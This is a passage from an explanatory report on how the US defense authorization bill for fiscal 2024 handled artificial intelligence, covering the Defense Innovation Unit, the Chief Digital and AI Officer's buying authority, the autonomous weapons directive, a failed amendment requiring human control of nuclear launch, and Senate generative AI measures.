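# Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in the US Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024

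## How the defense bill is made, and Pentagon AI policy before June 2023

The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024 (H.R. 2670, Public Law 118-31) set US defense policy for the year that began on 1 October 2023. Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA, every year, and this was the 63rd in a row. Most of it deals with matters such as pay, ships, aircraft and housing, but a small part deals with artificial intelligence and autonomous systems. That part covers who in the Pentagon brings in commercial technology, how the department buys AI, what it should do about generative models such as ChatGPT, and what it must tell Congress about its policy on autonomous weapons. Members of the House also tried to use the bill to keep humans in control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

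Because the NDAA reliably passes, it attracts proposals that might never get a vote on their own, and many of them are dropped before the final version. It therefore matters which version of the bill a 2023 AI provision comes from.

### From a subcommittee's draft to a law

The House and Senate Armed Services Committees each write a bill, working in parallel from the President's budget request. The House starts with "marks", drafts that subcommittee chairs propose for members to amend. Most AI matters go to the Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation (the cyber and innovation subcommittee). Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, chaired it in 2023. Once the subcommittee approves its mark, the full committee considers it with marks from six other subcommittees and the committee's chairman. According to the *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA process by the Congressional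 Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, the chairman's mark covers matters outside every subcommittee's jurisdiction, including the department's organization and its acquisition (purchasing) rules.

Thornberry (2021), a former chairman of the House committee, wrote that its full markup usually lasts twelve to twenty hours, all in public. The June 2023 markup took 17 hours, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. House Republicans' booklet on the bill, *FY24 National Defense Authorization Act*, reports that the committee considered more than 760 amendments and adopted 731. Because nearly all were adopted, an amendment's success in committee is weak evidence that it will become law. The Senate committee does most of its markup in private, so the public record of who wanted what is much fuller for the House.

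The bill then goes to the floor. In the House, the Rules Committee decides which amendments members may offer, and the House adopts many of them en bloc, with a single vote on a whole package. In July 2023 the House adopted 352 of the roughly 370 amendments that the rules allowed.

Both chambers must pass the same text. Usually a conference committee, drawn mainly from the two armed services committees, settles the differences and produces a version that neither chamber can amend. The conferees also publish a joint explanatory statement, which sets out what each chamber had proposed on each point and how the conferees resolved it, and lists the provisions they dropped. For example, Wifcon's *Acquisition Authority of the Director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center* reproduces the entry for an older provision that gave the Pentagon's AI office power to buy things. The House had proposed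 the idea as Section 805 of its bill, the Senate had nothing similar, and the Senate "recedes with edits", meaning that it accepted the House provision after changing the details. The provision became law as Section 808. Section numbers often change like this, and the same number in two versions of a bill can refer to unrelated provisions.

The calendar for the 2024 Act follows. The votes after the subcommittee stage come from the Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA Funding Authorizations and Legislative Activity* (2024).

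- 13 June 2023: the cyber and innovation subcommittee approves its mark unanimously.
- 21 June: the full House Armed Services Committee approves the bill, 58-1.
- 14 July: the House passes it, 219-210.
- 27 July: the Senate passes its own version, 86-11.
- 13 and 14 December: the Senate (87-13) and then the House (310-118) agree to the conference text.
- 22 December: President Joe Biden signs it.

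Support for the bill fell from 58-1 in committee to 219-210 on the House floor after a fight over abortion, transgender health care and diversity programs. AI had little to do with the drop.

### Authorizing is not funding

The NDAA authorizes spending but, with limited exceptions, does not provide the money. The legal power to commit money comes from separate appropriations acts, which other committees write. Congress can appropriate more or less than the NDAA authorized, or nothing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has concluded that an appropriation made without the authorization the law calls for is just as valid, with "no practical consequences". The 2024 Act authorized $874.2 billion, and the Congressional Research Service suggests treating such figures as an indicator of funding "rather than a floor or ceiling".

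So when the Act authorizes a sum for an AI program, the program may not receive the money. An NDAA's policy provisions, which can move an office or forbid a purchase, have the force of law regardless of what appropriators do, although a new program that needs money must still wait for an appropriation. Most of the AI provisions of 2023 are policy provisions.

### How hard Congress can push

Language on AI in the defense bill or its accompanying documents can bind the Pentagon strictly or hardly at all.

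The strongest form is a rule in the statute that permits, requires or forbids something. For example, the director of the AI office "may not obligate or expend more than $75,000,000" a year on new contracts under Section 808, and exceeding that limit would break the law.

A statute can also require a department to study something or report on it. Section 808 also required the Secretary of Defense to show Congress, by 15 March 2022, a working capability bought under the new authority. Such a duty is legally binding, but it requires only a document or a briefing. A department that delivers a thin report on time has mostly complied, and whether anything changes depends on what Congress does next.

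The weakest form is directive report language. Each armed services committee publishes a report alongside its bill, which can instruct an official to do something by a certain date, usually give a briefing or carry out a review. Nobody amends the report on the floor, the other chamber doesn't have to agree to it, and the President never signs it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on navigating the NDAA says such language is not legally binding, but that officials generally treat it as a mandate. They have good reason to comply, since the same committee will write next year's bill. GAO produced *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), a long audit, for example, partly because the Senate committee asked for it in its report on the 2024 bill.

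### The Defense Innovation Unit

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the subject of that audit, is the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into military use. The Secretary of Defense set it up in Mountain View, California, in 2015 as the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, because the technology the military wanted was increasingly coming from start-ups in Silicon Valley. The Department of Defense dropped "Experimental" from the name in August 2018. *Redesignation of the Defense Innovation Unit* (2018), the memo that made the change, described the unit as "no longer an experiment".

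DIU's main tool is the "other transaction" agreement, a kind of contract that is generally exempt from federal procurement regulations. The unit advertises a military problem, picks companies with promising solutions and pays them to build prototypes. If a prototype succeeds and the company won the prototype award competitively, the department can move to production without holding another competition. GAO counted 450 prototype awards from fiscal year 2016 through 2023, and DIU reported that 51 percent of the completed prototypes went on to production. Moves to production were increasing just before the 2024 bill, with Federal News Network reporting 17 in 2022, up from eight in fiscal 2021. DIU was still small by Pentagon standards. It and its sister programs had about $185 million in research and development money in fiscal 2023.

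The Defense Innovation Unit's place in the Pentagon hierarchy was contentious. From 2018 its director reported to the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, one level below the Secretary. Mike Brown, the director until September 2022, left complaining of too little support from the department's leadership, and an acting director then ran the unit for about seven months. On 4 April 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin named Doug Beck, an Apple vice president and Navy reservist, as director and had the post report directly to the Secretary (Albon, *Apple's Beck to lead Defense Innovation Unit at Pentagon*, 2023). The memo ordering this took effect immediately (Washington Technology, *Apple VP appointed to lead Defense Innovation Unit*, 2023).

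GAO's audit attributes the new reporting line to the December 2023 Act, but Austin had made the change by memo more than eight months earlier. DIU's director later testified to the House Armed Services Committee that Section 913 of the Act had codified it. This made the change harder to reverse, because a new secretary could have undone Austin's memo without Congress.

### The Chief Digital and AI Officer, and a $75 million limit

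The Pentagon has reorganized its central AI office more often than DIU. In 2018 it created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to move AI from research into operational use, and put it under the chief information officer. C4ISRNET's *Congress wants to boost the prominence of Pentagon's AI center* (2020) noted that the center could not buy anything on its own authority, a limit Congress was then about to change.

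The change came in Section 808 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, which required the Secretary of Defense to give the center's director the contracting powers of an agency head, along with an acquisition executive and at least ten staff from the department's existing workforce. New contracts could not exceed $75 million in any fiscal year, and the authority would end on 1 October 2025. That cap equaled about 0.05 percent of the roughly $139 billion Congress authorized for defense research and development in fiscal 2023. But it applied only to this office, and the military services could still buy AI through their own channels.

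In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks established the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) as the center's successor. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes the new office as an elevation because it reported directly to the deputy secretary. A memo of 1 February 2022 transferred the center's powers, including its buying authority, to CDAO. But in a slide deck for industry, CDAO's acquisition chief dates the opening of a working procurement office to 30 November 2023 (Pikar, in *Welcome*). By then Congress had nearly finished the 2024 Act, and Section 808 was due to expire in 22 months.

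### What Directive 3000.09 requires, and what it leaves open

A separate policy, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons. The department first issued it in November 2012 and reissued it on 25 January 2023 with Hicks's approval. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons still listed the 2023 version as the latest. Because the directive is an internal rule, the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

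The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group but a model of tank is not, so a homing missile fired at one column of tanks is semi-autonomous, while a missile sent to find and hit any tank of a given model would be autonomous.

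For both kinds, the central requirement is a design that leaves the people in command of the weapon, and those who run it, able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". More concrete demands surround it:

- The weapon must go through realistic testing, including against an adversary who adapts.
- It must complete its attack within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must break off or go back to the operator.
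- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and switch functions off.
- Any AI in the weapon must be consistent with the department's AI Ethical Principles of 2020, one of which is the ability to deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior.

Autonomous weapons also generally need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Some autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, chiefly supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at equipment rather than people. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

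The directive does not ban lethal autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023), in the edition lawmakers had that May, corrected "a number of news reports" that said otherwise, and stated that the United States had no such weapons in its inventory. The directive also does not require a person to approve each shot. People can exercise "human judgment" when they decide when, where and why to use the weapon, and the US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term that sets no fixed level of judgment. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines or unarmed drones.

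Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, reviewed the new text line by line in *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023). The phrase about human judgment had not changed. Some requirements had become stricter, with a new limit on area and a new rule that substantially modified weapons be approved again. Others had become looser. Testing had to "provide sufficient confidence" where it once had to "ensure", and a supervised defensive weapon could now be exempt from senior review without people stationed beside it. Breaking Defense found no major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical and legal risks.

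The critics are right that the directive sets out a procedure for approving autonomous weapons rather than blocking them. Scharre's reading suggests that the procedure still imposes some limits, since a weapon with no bounds in time or area could not be approved. How strict it is in practice depends on three or four officials whose decisions are mostly not public, so Congress had a reason to ask for more information.

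### Generative AI arrives

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and its more capable GPT-4 model in March 2023. In May its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate subcommittee about how to regulate the technology. When the House subcommittees published their marks on 12 June, lawmakers had known for only about six months that software could write passable reports, computer code and propaganda on request.

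The Pentagon's existing rules provided little guidance on chatbots. Directive 3000.09 did not apply to a chatbot that summarizes intelligence, because it is not a weapon system. The 2020 ethical principles applied, but only in general terms. Section 808 capped one office's spending on new AI contracts but did not specify which models the department should trust or how it should test them.

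## What the House proposed in June and July 2023

In the summer of 2023, the House's AI proposals mostly concerned who in the Pentagon buys commercial technology and what the department must tell Congress about the AI and autonomous weapons it already had rules for. The House did very little about generative AI.

Most of the detail is in the House Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc #1* (2023), a package of 52 amendments that the committee adopted together in June. Thirty-seven of them changed only the committee's report, usually to ask for a briefing or a study. The other 15 changed the bill itself. Judging by the section titles in Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), which reproduces the House text, all 15 were still in the bill when the House passed it on 14 July.

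### One request about large language models

Only one of the 52 amendments mentions large language models, and none uses the term "generative AI". Jeff Jackson, a North Carolina Democrat, wrote that amendment as directive report language. He praised US export controls on the chips and supercomputer parts that developers use to build large language models, and directed the Secretary of Defense to report by 1 December 2023 on foreign adversaries' AI, including their efforts to get around those controls. Jackson treated language models as something China might build, and didn't ask how the Pentagon should test, buy or use them.

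Two other requests involved language software. Michael Turner, an Ohio Republican, asked for a report on using commercial machine translation to work through a backlog of foreign-language intelligence material. Rob Wittman, a Virginia Republican, asked for a briefing on whether speech recognition and "natural language understanding" could help troops control drones while patrolling on foot or flying an aircraft.

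No section title in the House-passed bill mentions generative AI or language models either. CSET, a Georgetown University center that studies security and emerging technology, compared the two chambers' bills and listed a generative AI provision only in the Senate's, which would create a prize competition for tools that detect and watermark the technology's output. The Senate was writing its bill over the same weeks, so the technology's novelty may explain only some of the House's silence.

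### A permanent Defense Innovation Unit with a network around it

The House was much more ambitious about DIU. Section 911 of the subcommittee's mark would have put Austin's April memo into law by having the unit's director report directly to the Secretary. Gallagher wanted more, and an amendment dated 14 June, the day after the subcommittee approved the mark, replaced the section with twelve pages of text.

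Gallagher's text would establish DIU permanently in law. The Secretary would appoint a director and a deputy with substantial experience in innovation and commercial technology. The director could present views directly to the Secretary without clearing them with anyone else in the department. DIU would become the Pentagon's main point of contact for start-ups and venture capital investors and coordinate other defense offices' work on commercial technology.

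Gallagher's amendment also added DIU to the two sections of law that govern other transaction agreements. Those sections already named the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. DIU was already awarding such agreements, but it relied on authority delegated by other officials because the statute didn't name it.

DIU can pay for a prototype, but it usually needs the Army, Navy or Air Force to buy the finished product in quantity. To address this, the rest of Gallagher's amendment proposed a "nontraditional innovation fielding enterprise", a network run by DIU's director. Within 120 days of the law taking effect, each service secretary would have to name one existing organization in each armed force they oversee as that force's lead. The director would choose projects, fund the lead organizations to carry them out, and report on progress twice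 a year to the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

The network would handle "nontraditional" capabilities, meaning those that could draw heavily on commercial innovation or outside capital and depended little on equipment already in the field. Cheap commercial drones would probably qualify, but a new radar for an existing fighter probably wouldn't.

A board chaired by DIU's director would set the network's priorities. Its members would include the service leads, the director of the Joint Staff and the CDAO. Each year the board would have to identify at least 10 military objectives that the department could support with nontraditional products fielded at scale within three years. For each objective it would write requirements and a budget, then ask companies and public bodies for proposals. The Pentagon normally sets requirements and budgets through separate processes, so giving one board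 both jobs would have been a real change.

The amendment's weak point was funding, because it let the director distribute "funds made available" for the network but specified no amount. Even if DIU and its sister programs had spent all their fiscal 2023 research money on the 10 objectives, each would have received about $18.5 million, which would make it hard to field much at scale. The amendment also didn't require a military service to pay for production once a project succeeded. Gallagher seems to have anticipated at least the staffing problem, since the amendment required the Secretary to check whether DIU had enough people for its new duties and to send Congress a plan for fixing and funding any shortfall.

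The House passed all this as Section 925. It also passed Section 901, which refocused the post of under secretary for research and engineering, DIU's former superior, and renamed it Under Secretary of Defense for Science and Innovation Integration. The title in the mark had been "Technology Integration and Innovation" until Gallagher changed it the day before the full committee met. In report language from Wittman, the committee expressed concern that the under secretary's office had "neither fully nor sufficiently executed the authorities granted to it", and asked GAO to review its work by 23 February 2024.

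Wittman also had questions about DIU, which the House Armed Services Committee was giving more power. In the same package, he requested a briefing on DIU's coordination with the intelligence agencies, because its investments often overlapped with theirs. Another of his items, in a package of amendments to the chairman's mark, required the department to ensure that DIU screened potential partners for foreign influence, "particularly by the CCP", according to the committee's summary.

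### A bigger budget for the AI office, and a way to stop bad AI

Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, proposed raising the AI office's limit on new contracts from $75 million a year to $125 million. The committee listed the amendment as "technical corrections", although it proposed a two-thirds increase.

LaLota's amendment also moved the expiry of the office's buying authority from 1 October 2025 to 1 October 2029, which probably mattered more. Under the old date, CDAO's new procurement office would have had less than two years to use it, and vendors and contracting officers have little reason to put effort into a purchasing route that will soon expire. The House passed the change as Section 826.

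Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, wrote the most demanding oversight provision, which became Section 220. It covered any AI technology the department used, including office software and weapons. The Secretary, working through the CDAO, would have to create a process to assess whether a system was "functioning responsibly", and to report and fix any that wasn't. If the fix failed, the department would have to stop using the system until it found a fix that worked.

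The department would have to start using the process within 120 days of enactment and brief both armed services committees on its criteria within 160 days. Within a year of enactment, it would have to finish putting the process in place and send the committees a final report. It would also have to explain the process to the people who build these systems and to the troops who use them.

Jacobs's text didn't define "responsibly". It left the Secretary to write the criteria, taking account of those the department already had, so a lenient Secretary could have set a standard that nearly every system met. But the duty to stop using a failing system was stricter than anything in the 2020 ethical principles, under which people only had to be able to deactivate a system that misbehaved. Jacobs's text also contained no waiver, unlike Directive 3000.09.

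Several smaller provisions gave the department particular jobs:

- Pat Fallon, a Texas Republican, proposed a pilot program to plan aerial refueling and manage fuel with AI in places where an enemy is attacking supply lines (Section 345). The CDAO would start it within 90 days, coordinate with the commands responsible for transport and the Indo-Pacific, and report first results within 270 days. It would end on 1 January 2027.
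- Morgan Luttrell, another Texas Republican, had the Pentagon's central buyer of cyber data products evaluate AI security tools too (Section 1503).
- Section 1087 gave the department a year to certify that it had issued guidance on collaboration between its various AI offices, as GAO had recommended.

Fallon's pilot is the only one of these that would have put AI to work on a specific military task.

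### Telling Congress about autonomous weapons

None of the House's provisions on autonomy would have banned a weapon or changed the conditions for approving one. They asked for information.

Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed that the Secretary brief Congress within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. The briefing would describe the change and the reasons for it. The House passed this as Section 266. It would have ensured that lawmakers heard about any change, but only afterward, with no chance to object before the new rule took effect. It also would not have required officials to report approving a new autonomous weapon or waiving its review under the existing policy.

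A second proposal from Kim covered deeper questions but had less force because it was report language. It directed the under secretary for policy to report by 31 January 2024 on the law governing lethal autonomous systems: who may approve and use them, what rules apply to their design, and how existing law on accountability and the use of force would apply when one of them kills someone. The under secretary's report was also to cover the effects of unintended bias and "deception capabilities" in AI decision tools. The committee said it was concerned that the legal implications "may require stricter scrutiny". The report was to be unclassified, apart from an optional annex, so it could have given the public an unusually full account of the Pentagon's legal position.

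According to CSET's summary, two other sections dealt with how the department organizes its work on autonomy. Section 264 ordered a study of whether to set up one central platform for developing and testing autonomy software, and of which existing systems could take such software and keep operating without GPS or communications. Section 930 directed the department to create a framework for classifying autonomous capabilities so that it could plan and budget for them better. Directive 3000.09 already sorts weapons by who selects the targets, but that distinction is of little use in budgeting for systems such as self-driving trucks.

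### Lieu's amendment on nuclear launch

The House's attempt to legislate on nuclear launch began with a separate bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it on 26 April 2023 with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Senate version. The bill would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a nuclear launch, with an autonomous weapons system that lacked "meaningful human control". According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, the bill defined an autonomous weapons system much as Directive 3000.09 does. The House bill went to two committees and did not advance.

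The defense bill offered a better route than the April bill. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10* (Lieu, 2023), a draft dated 29 June, proposed that the Secretary of Defense have a duty to ensure that every nuclear launch required "meaningful human control". This duty replaced the earlier bill's spending ban, and the amendment dropped the reference to autonomous systems. It kept the definition of meaningful human control as human control of "the selection and engagement of targets" and of "the time, location, and manner of use" of the weapon system.

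On 10 July Lieu submitted a revision that cut the definition and kept the one-sentence duty. He may have cut the definition because it was hard to apply to nuclear weapons. It came from the debate about autonomous battlefield weapons, where the worry is a machine that picks its own targets. Nuclear planners choose many targets long before any launch, and it isn't clear whether a choice made years ago counts as human control of target selection today. The revision avoided that question, but it also removed the only test for whether the Secretary had complied.

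The bill that the House passed four days later has no such requirement among its sections. Sections 1631 to 1645 deal with nuclear forces, including the Sentinel missile, a sea-launched cruise missile and the retirement of an old bomb. Nothing else in the table of contents covers human control of a launch. The Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023) shows that floor debate followed the Rules Committee's numbered list of amendments, so the committee could keep a proposal from a vote by leaving it off the list. Lieu's proposal either never reached the floor or was not adopted there.

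Lieu tried again with the defense appropriations bill. In September, *Amendment to H.R. 4365, as Reported* (Lieu, 2023) proposed barring the use of the bill's money to launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The amendment returned to a spending ban, again without defining meaningful human control, and would have covered only that bill's money. The House Rules Committee once more limited members to amendments it had printed. In February 2024, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2024) was still promoting the April 2023 bill as the way to keep AI out of launch decisions.

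| Text | Legal form | Only autonomous systems? | Defines meaningful human control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 bill | Ban on federal spending | Yes | Yes |
| 29 June amendment | Duty on the Secretary of Defense | No | Yes |
| 10 July revision | Duty on the Secretary of Defense | No | No |
| September amendment | Ban on spending from one bill | No | No |

### Would the amendment have changed anything?

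The proposal had support in both parties. Buck, who accepted other military uses of AI, told reporters that using it to deploy nuclear weapons without a human chain of command was "reckless, dangerous, and should be prohibited", according to Common Dreams (2023).

The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already committed it to keeping a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand 'human control' in defense policy bill* (Kasperowicz, 2023) reported for Fox News that military leaders said they already followed the idea. But the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2023), announcing the April bill, said its purpose was to protect the launch process from "any future change in policy". A later administration can rewrite a policy review without asking Congress, but not a statute. The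 House used the same reasoning when it wrote DIU's reporting line into law after Austin had already ordered it by memo. Beyer was still pressing the point in 2026, in a bill on AI weapons generally that Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) covered.

This answer works well for the June draft but less well for the July revision, whose undefined standard would give a lot of room to a future Secretary who wanted to automate more of the launch process. Meaningful human control might include an officer having thirty seconds to approve a computer's recommendation, or a person having switched on an automatic system the week before. A defender of the revision could reply that Directive 3000.09 also leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" open to interpretation, and that a vague law is still harder to ignore than no law. The revision would at least have ruled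 out a launch with no human involvement, though the Secretary would have decided how much involvement was enough.

The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and Lieu's amendment would have left that authority in place for any launch the president personally ordered, since the president would have supplied the human decision. It required no one else's consent and ruled out no target or weapon. It was meant to prevent a president from handing the decision to a machine in advance, for instance through a system that retaliates automatically after an attack has killed the country's leaders. Anyone who thinks a president should have that option would have had a real reason to oppose the amendment.

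Both drafts had a larger gap because they covered the launch but not the information behind it. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president with a few minutes to decide ordered a strike, the order would probably satisfy even the June definition, because a human chose the target and the time. The Nuclear Posture Review's promise was broader because it included the steps that inform a president's decision. Another request from Jeff Jackson was also broader. It called for a report on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that carry warnings to the president and orders back to the forces. The House Armed Services Committee (2023) included this request in its package on strategic forces.

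## What the House and Senate agreed in December 2023

The final Act includes most of the House's AI provisions, several of them in a weaker form. It leaves out most of the House's more ambitious plans for buying commercial technology. It also contains a group of generative AI measures, which came mainly from the Senate.

| Proposal | Where it came from | Outcome | Section of the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
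| Permanent DIU reporting to the Secretary | House, Section 925 | Became law | 913 |
| Fielding network run by DIU | House, Section 925 | Apparently dropped | None |
| New name for the under secretary for research and engineering | House, Section 901 | Dropped | None |
| AI office's buying authority extended to 2029 | House, Section 826 | Became law | 1541 |
| AI office's annual limit raised to $125 million | House, Section 826 | Dropped; limit stays at $75 million | None |
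| Process for fixing or stopping irresponsible AI | House, Section 220 | Became law with a different test | 1544(b) |
| Briefing on changes to autonomous weapons policy | House, Section 266 | Became law | 251 |
| Study of a central platform for autonomy software | House, Section 264 | Not among the Act's research or AI sections | None |
| AI pilot for aerial refueling | House, Section 345 | Became law | 346 |
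| Repeated competitions for expendable systems | House, Section 851 | Dropped, no reason given | None |
| Prize for detecting and watermarking AI output | Senate, Section 218 | Became law | 1543 |
| Bug bounty for foundational AI models | Senate | Became law; running it is optional | 1542 |
| AI strategy and planning duties | Chiefly Senate | Became law | 1544(a) |
| Study of vulnerabilities in military AI | Senate | Became law | 1545 |
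| Human control of nuclear launch | Lieu's amendment, absent from the House-passed bill | Not enacted | None |

Congress had skipped a formal conference for the previous two defense bills. It convened one for the 2024 bill, and the conferees filed their text and joint explanatory statement on 6 December 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA*. The Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2670* (2023) shows that Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chaired the House committee, brought the agreement to the House floor under suspension of the rules. That procedure bars amendments and requires a two-thirds majority, which the agreement exceeded by 24 votes.

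### DIU without its network

Section 913 gave DIU a permanent place in law. It took effect on 19 June 2024, 180 days after the signing, according to a note to the US Code as republished on CustomsMobile. The delay mattered little because DIU's director already reported to the Secretary under Austin's memo.

The House and Senate seem to have dropped the "nontraditional innovation fielding enterprise". The House section's title named both DIU and the enterprise, but the resulting section of the US Code is titled "Defense Innovation Unit". The code still uses some of Gallagher's vocabulary, such as "nontraditional capabilities". Without the enterprise, DIU got legal standing but still depended on persuading the military services to buy what it had prototyped.

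Two related proposals also failed. House Section 851 would have used repeated competitions to buy "attritable" systems, the Pentagon's word for equipment cheap enough to lose in combat. The House gave up this provision. Its entry in the part of the joint explanatory statement that Wifcon reproduces ends with "The House recedes" and includes no explanation. Both chambers had also proposed similar pilot programs to speed up the production of advanced capabilities with private partners, but the conferees adopted neither and gave no reason.

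The negotiators explained some of their choices. For example, they rejected a House plan to steer promising small-business research into the services' future budgets because they first wanted to see the results of a similar pilot that the intelligence agencies had recently begun. They also replaced a House provision requiring GAO to report on other transaction agreements, DIU's main contracting tool, with an instruction outside the statute. The report was due by 1 February 2025 and was to name every contractor that had received more than $20 million through these agreements in fiscal 2022 and 2023. GAO works for Congress, so the change probably made little difference.

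The House also failed to rename the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, who formerly oversaw DIU. The Act still uses that title when it puts the official in charge of the watermarking prize. Elsewhere it gives a council seat to an under secretary for "Research and Evaluation", a post that does not exist. This is presumably a drafting error for the same official.

Rittenberg reviewed the Act for SSTI, a nonprofit that promotes technology-based economic development. He found that it had fewer provisions on research, technology and entrepreneurship than the drafts, but thought it could still stabilize some of the department's recent innovation work. That fairly describes what happened to DIU, which became harder to abolish but gained little new power to get equipment into the field.

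### More years for the AI office, but no higher limit

Only one of the House's two changes to CDAO's buying authority, the extension, became law. Section 1541 moves the expiry date from 1 October 2025 to 1 October 2029, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")*, 2023). The section also applies the existing dollar limit, unchanged, to fiscal years 2024 through 2029.

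The extension was worth more than the higher limit would have been:

| Terms | Most CDAO could commit to new contracts from fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|
| Old law: $75 million a year for two years | $150 million |
| Higher limit only: $125 million a year for two years | $250 million |
| The Act: $75 million a year for six years | $450 million |
| House bill: $125 million a year for six years | $750 million |

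These are ceilings, and CDAO would still need appropriations to reach them.

Congress attached conditions that suggest some impatience with how little the department had done with the authority since 2021. Within 30 days of enactment, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment had to send Congress a plan for delegating and using the authority. Within 90 days, CDAO had to demonstrate a working capability delivered under it, list the requirements and funding involved, and describe how it might also use other agencies' buying powers. The new wording also requires the office to have its minimum of 10 full-time employees "at any given time", so the department can't meet the minimum once and then let staffing fall below it.

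### Generative AI arrives from the Senate

The Senate committee's bill already contained several AI provisions when it left committee on 11 July. Kaushik, Alexander and Titus (2023) listed them in a table, *FY24 NDAA AI Tracker*, for the Federation of American Scientists. The clearest Senate contribution is the detection and watermarking prize, which CSET's comparison lists as Section 218 of the Senate bill. The bug bounty, the vulnerability study and most of the strategy duties also came from the Senate.

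Section 1543 gave the Secretary of Defense 270 days to set up a prize competition, the "Generative AI Detection and Watermark Competition", open to companies, universities, federal agencies and federally funded research centers. It covered tools for detection, which identifies content produced by generative AI, and watermarking, which embeds data in the content to attribute it to generative AI. The competition was meant to help move such tools from prototype to production. The section specifies no prize money, and the authority for the competition ended on 31 December 2025. If the department used the full 270 days, the competition would have had about 15 months to run.

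Watermarks help only when the content's creator uses a tool that adds them, and foreign propagandists have good reason to avoid such tools. Detection is therefore the more valuable half of the competition for the military, and probably the harder one. Section 1524, in AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle C ("Cyberspace-Related Matters")* (2023), requires a pilot program that attaches a verifiable history to the department's own published photographs and videos, so that viewers can check whether an image is genuine. The pilot ends on 1 January 2027.

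Section 1542's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find and report flaws, covers "foundational artificial intelligence models" being integrated into the department's missions. The section defines these as adaptive generative models that are trained on broad unlabeled data and can do different tasks with minimal fine-tuning. The definition includes the large language models behind chatbots but not a program trained on labeled photographs to recognize ships, so the bounty leaves out much of the AI that the military was already using.

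CDAO "shall develop" the program within 180 days, subject to appropriations, and "may carry out" what it develops, but the section explicitly does not require the department to implement it. CDAO could therefore comply by writing a plan and briefing Congress on it within the year, even if it never paid anyone for finding a bug.

There is a reasonable case for this caution, because the department had few such models in use in December 2023 and could not invite strangers to attack the important ones, which commercial vendors owned. Another clause addresses the ownership problem by requiring the Secretary to ensure, "as may be appropriate", that contracts allow for participation in the program. Even so, Congress could have made the program mandatory for any model that reached a certain stage of use. The wording it chose does not require anyone to test a model this way, however widely troops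 come to rely on it.

Section 1545 gave the Defense Department a year to study the weaknesses of AI-enabled military applications, with interim findings due after 180 days and an unclassified final report. Much of the study concerns problems that ordinary software testing handles badly. The department had to examine what happens when several AI applications interact, and whether giving them more "agency" makes new and unexpected behavior harder to detect. It also had to assess whether decision-support systems would survive and remain traceable under attack. The study had to identify research gaps that lacked adequate funding, which could give the committees material for a later bill.

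### Fourteen duties in 120 days

Section 1544(a) gives the Secretary of Defense fourteen duties. Several are administrative, such as creating a common vocabulary for AI, setting a schedule for reviewing the 2018 AI strategy and assessing the technical workforce. Four others matter more for generative AI and the use of force.

The first is a strategic plan for developing, using and securing generative AI. It must include a policy on how the department uses the technology and defends against an adversary's use of it. Congress left the content of that policy to the Secretary, who could have satisfied the law by either banning chatbots from official work or encouraging their use everywhere.

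The Secretary must also develop and implement a plan to protect AI models, expressly including large language models, along with their data and algorithms, during training, development and live use. Including training is sensible because an attacker who corrupts the training data may never need to break into the finished system.

Another duty is to identify relevant commercial language models and make them available, "as appropriate", on classified networks. The military keeps these networks separate from the public internet, so people working on them could not open a commercial chatbot in a browser. This is one of the few places where the Act pushes the department to use generative AI, and the department must implement the plan as well as write it. Under the words "as appropriate", officials can still decide that a given model or network isn't suitable.

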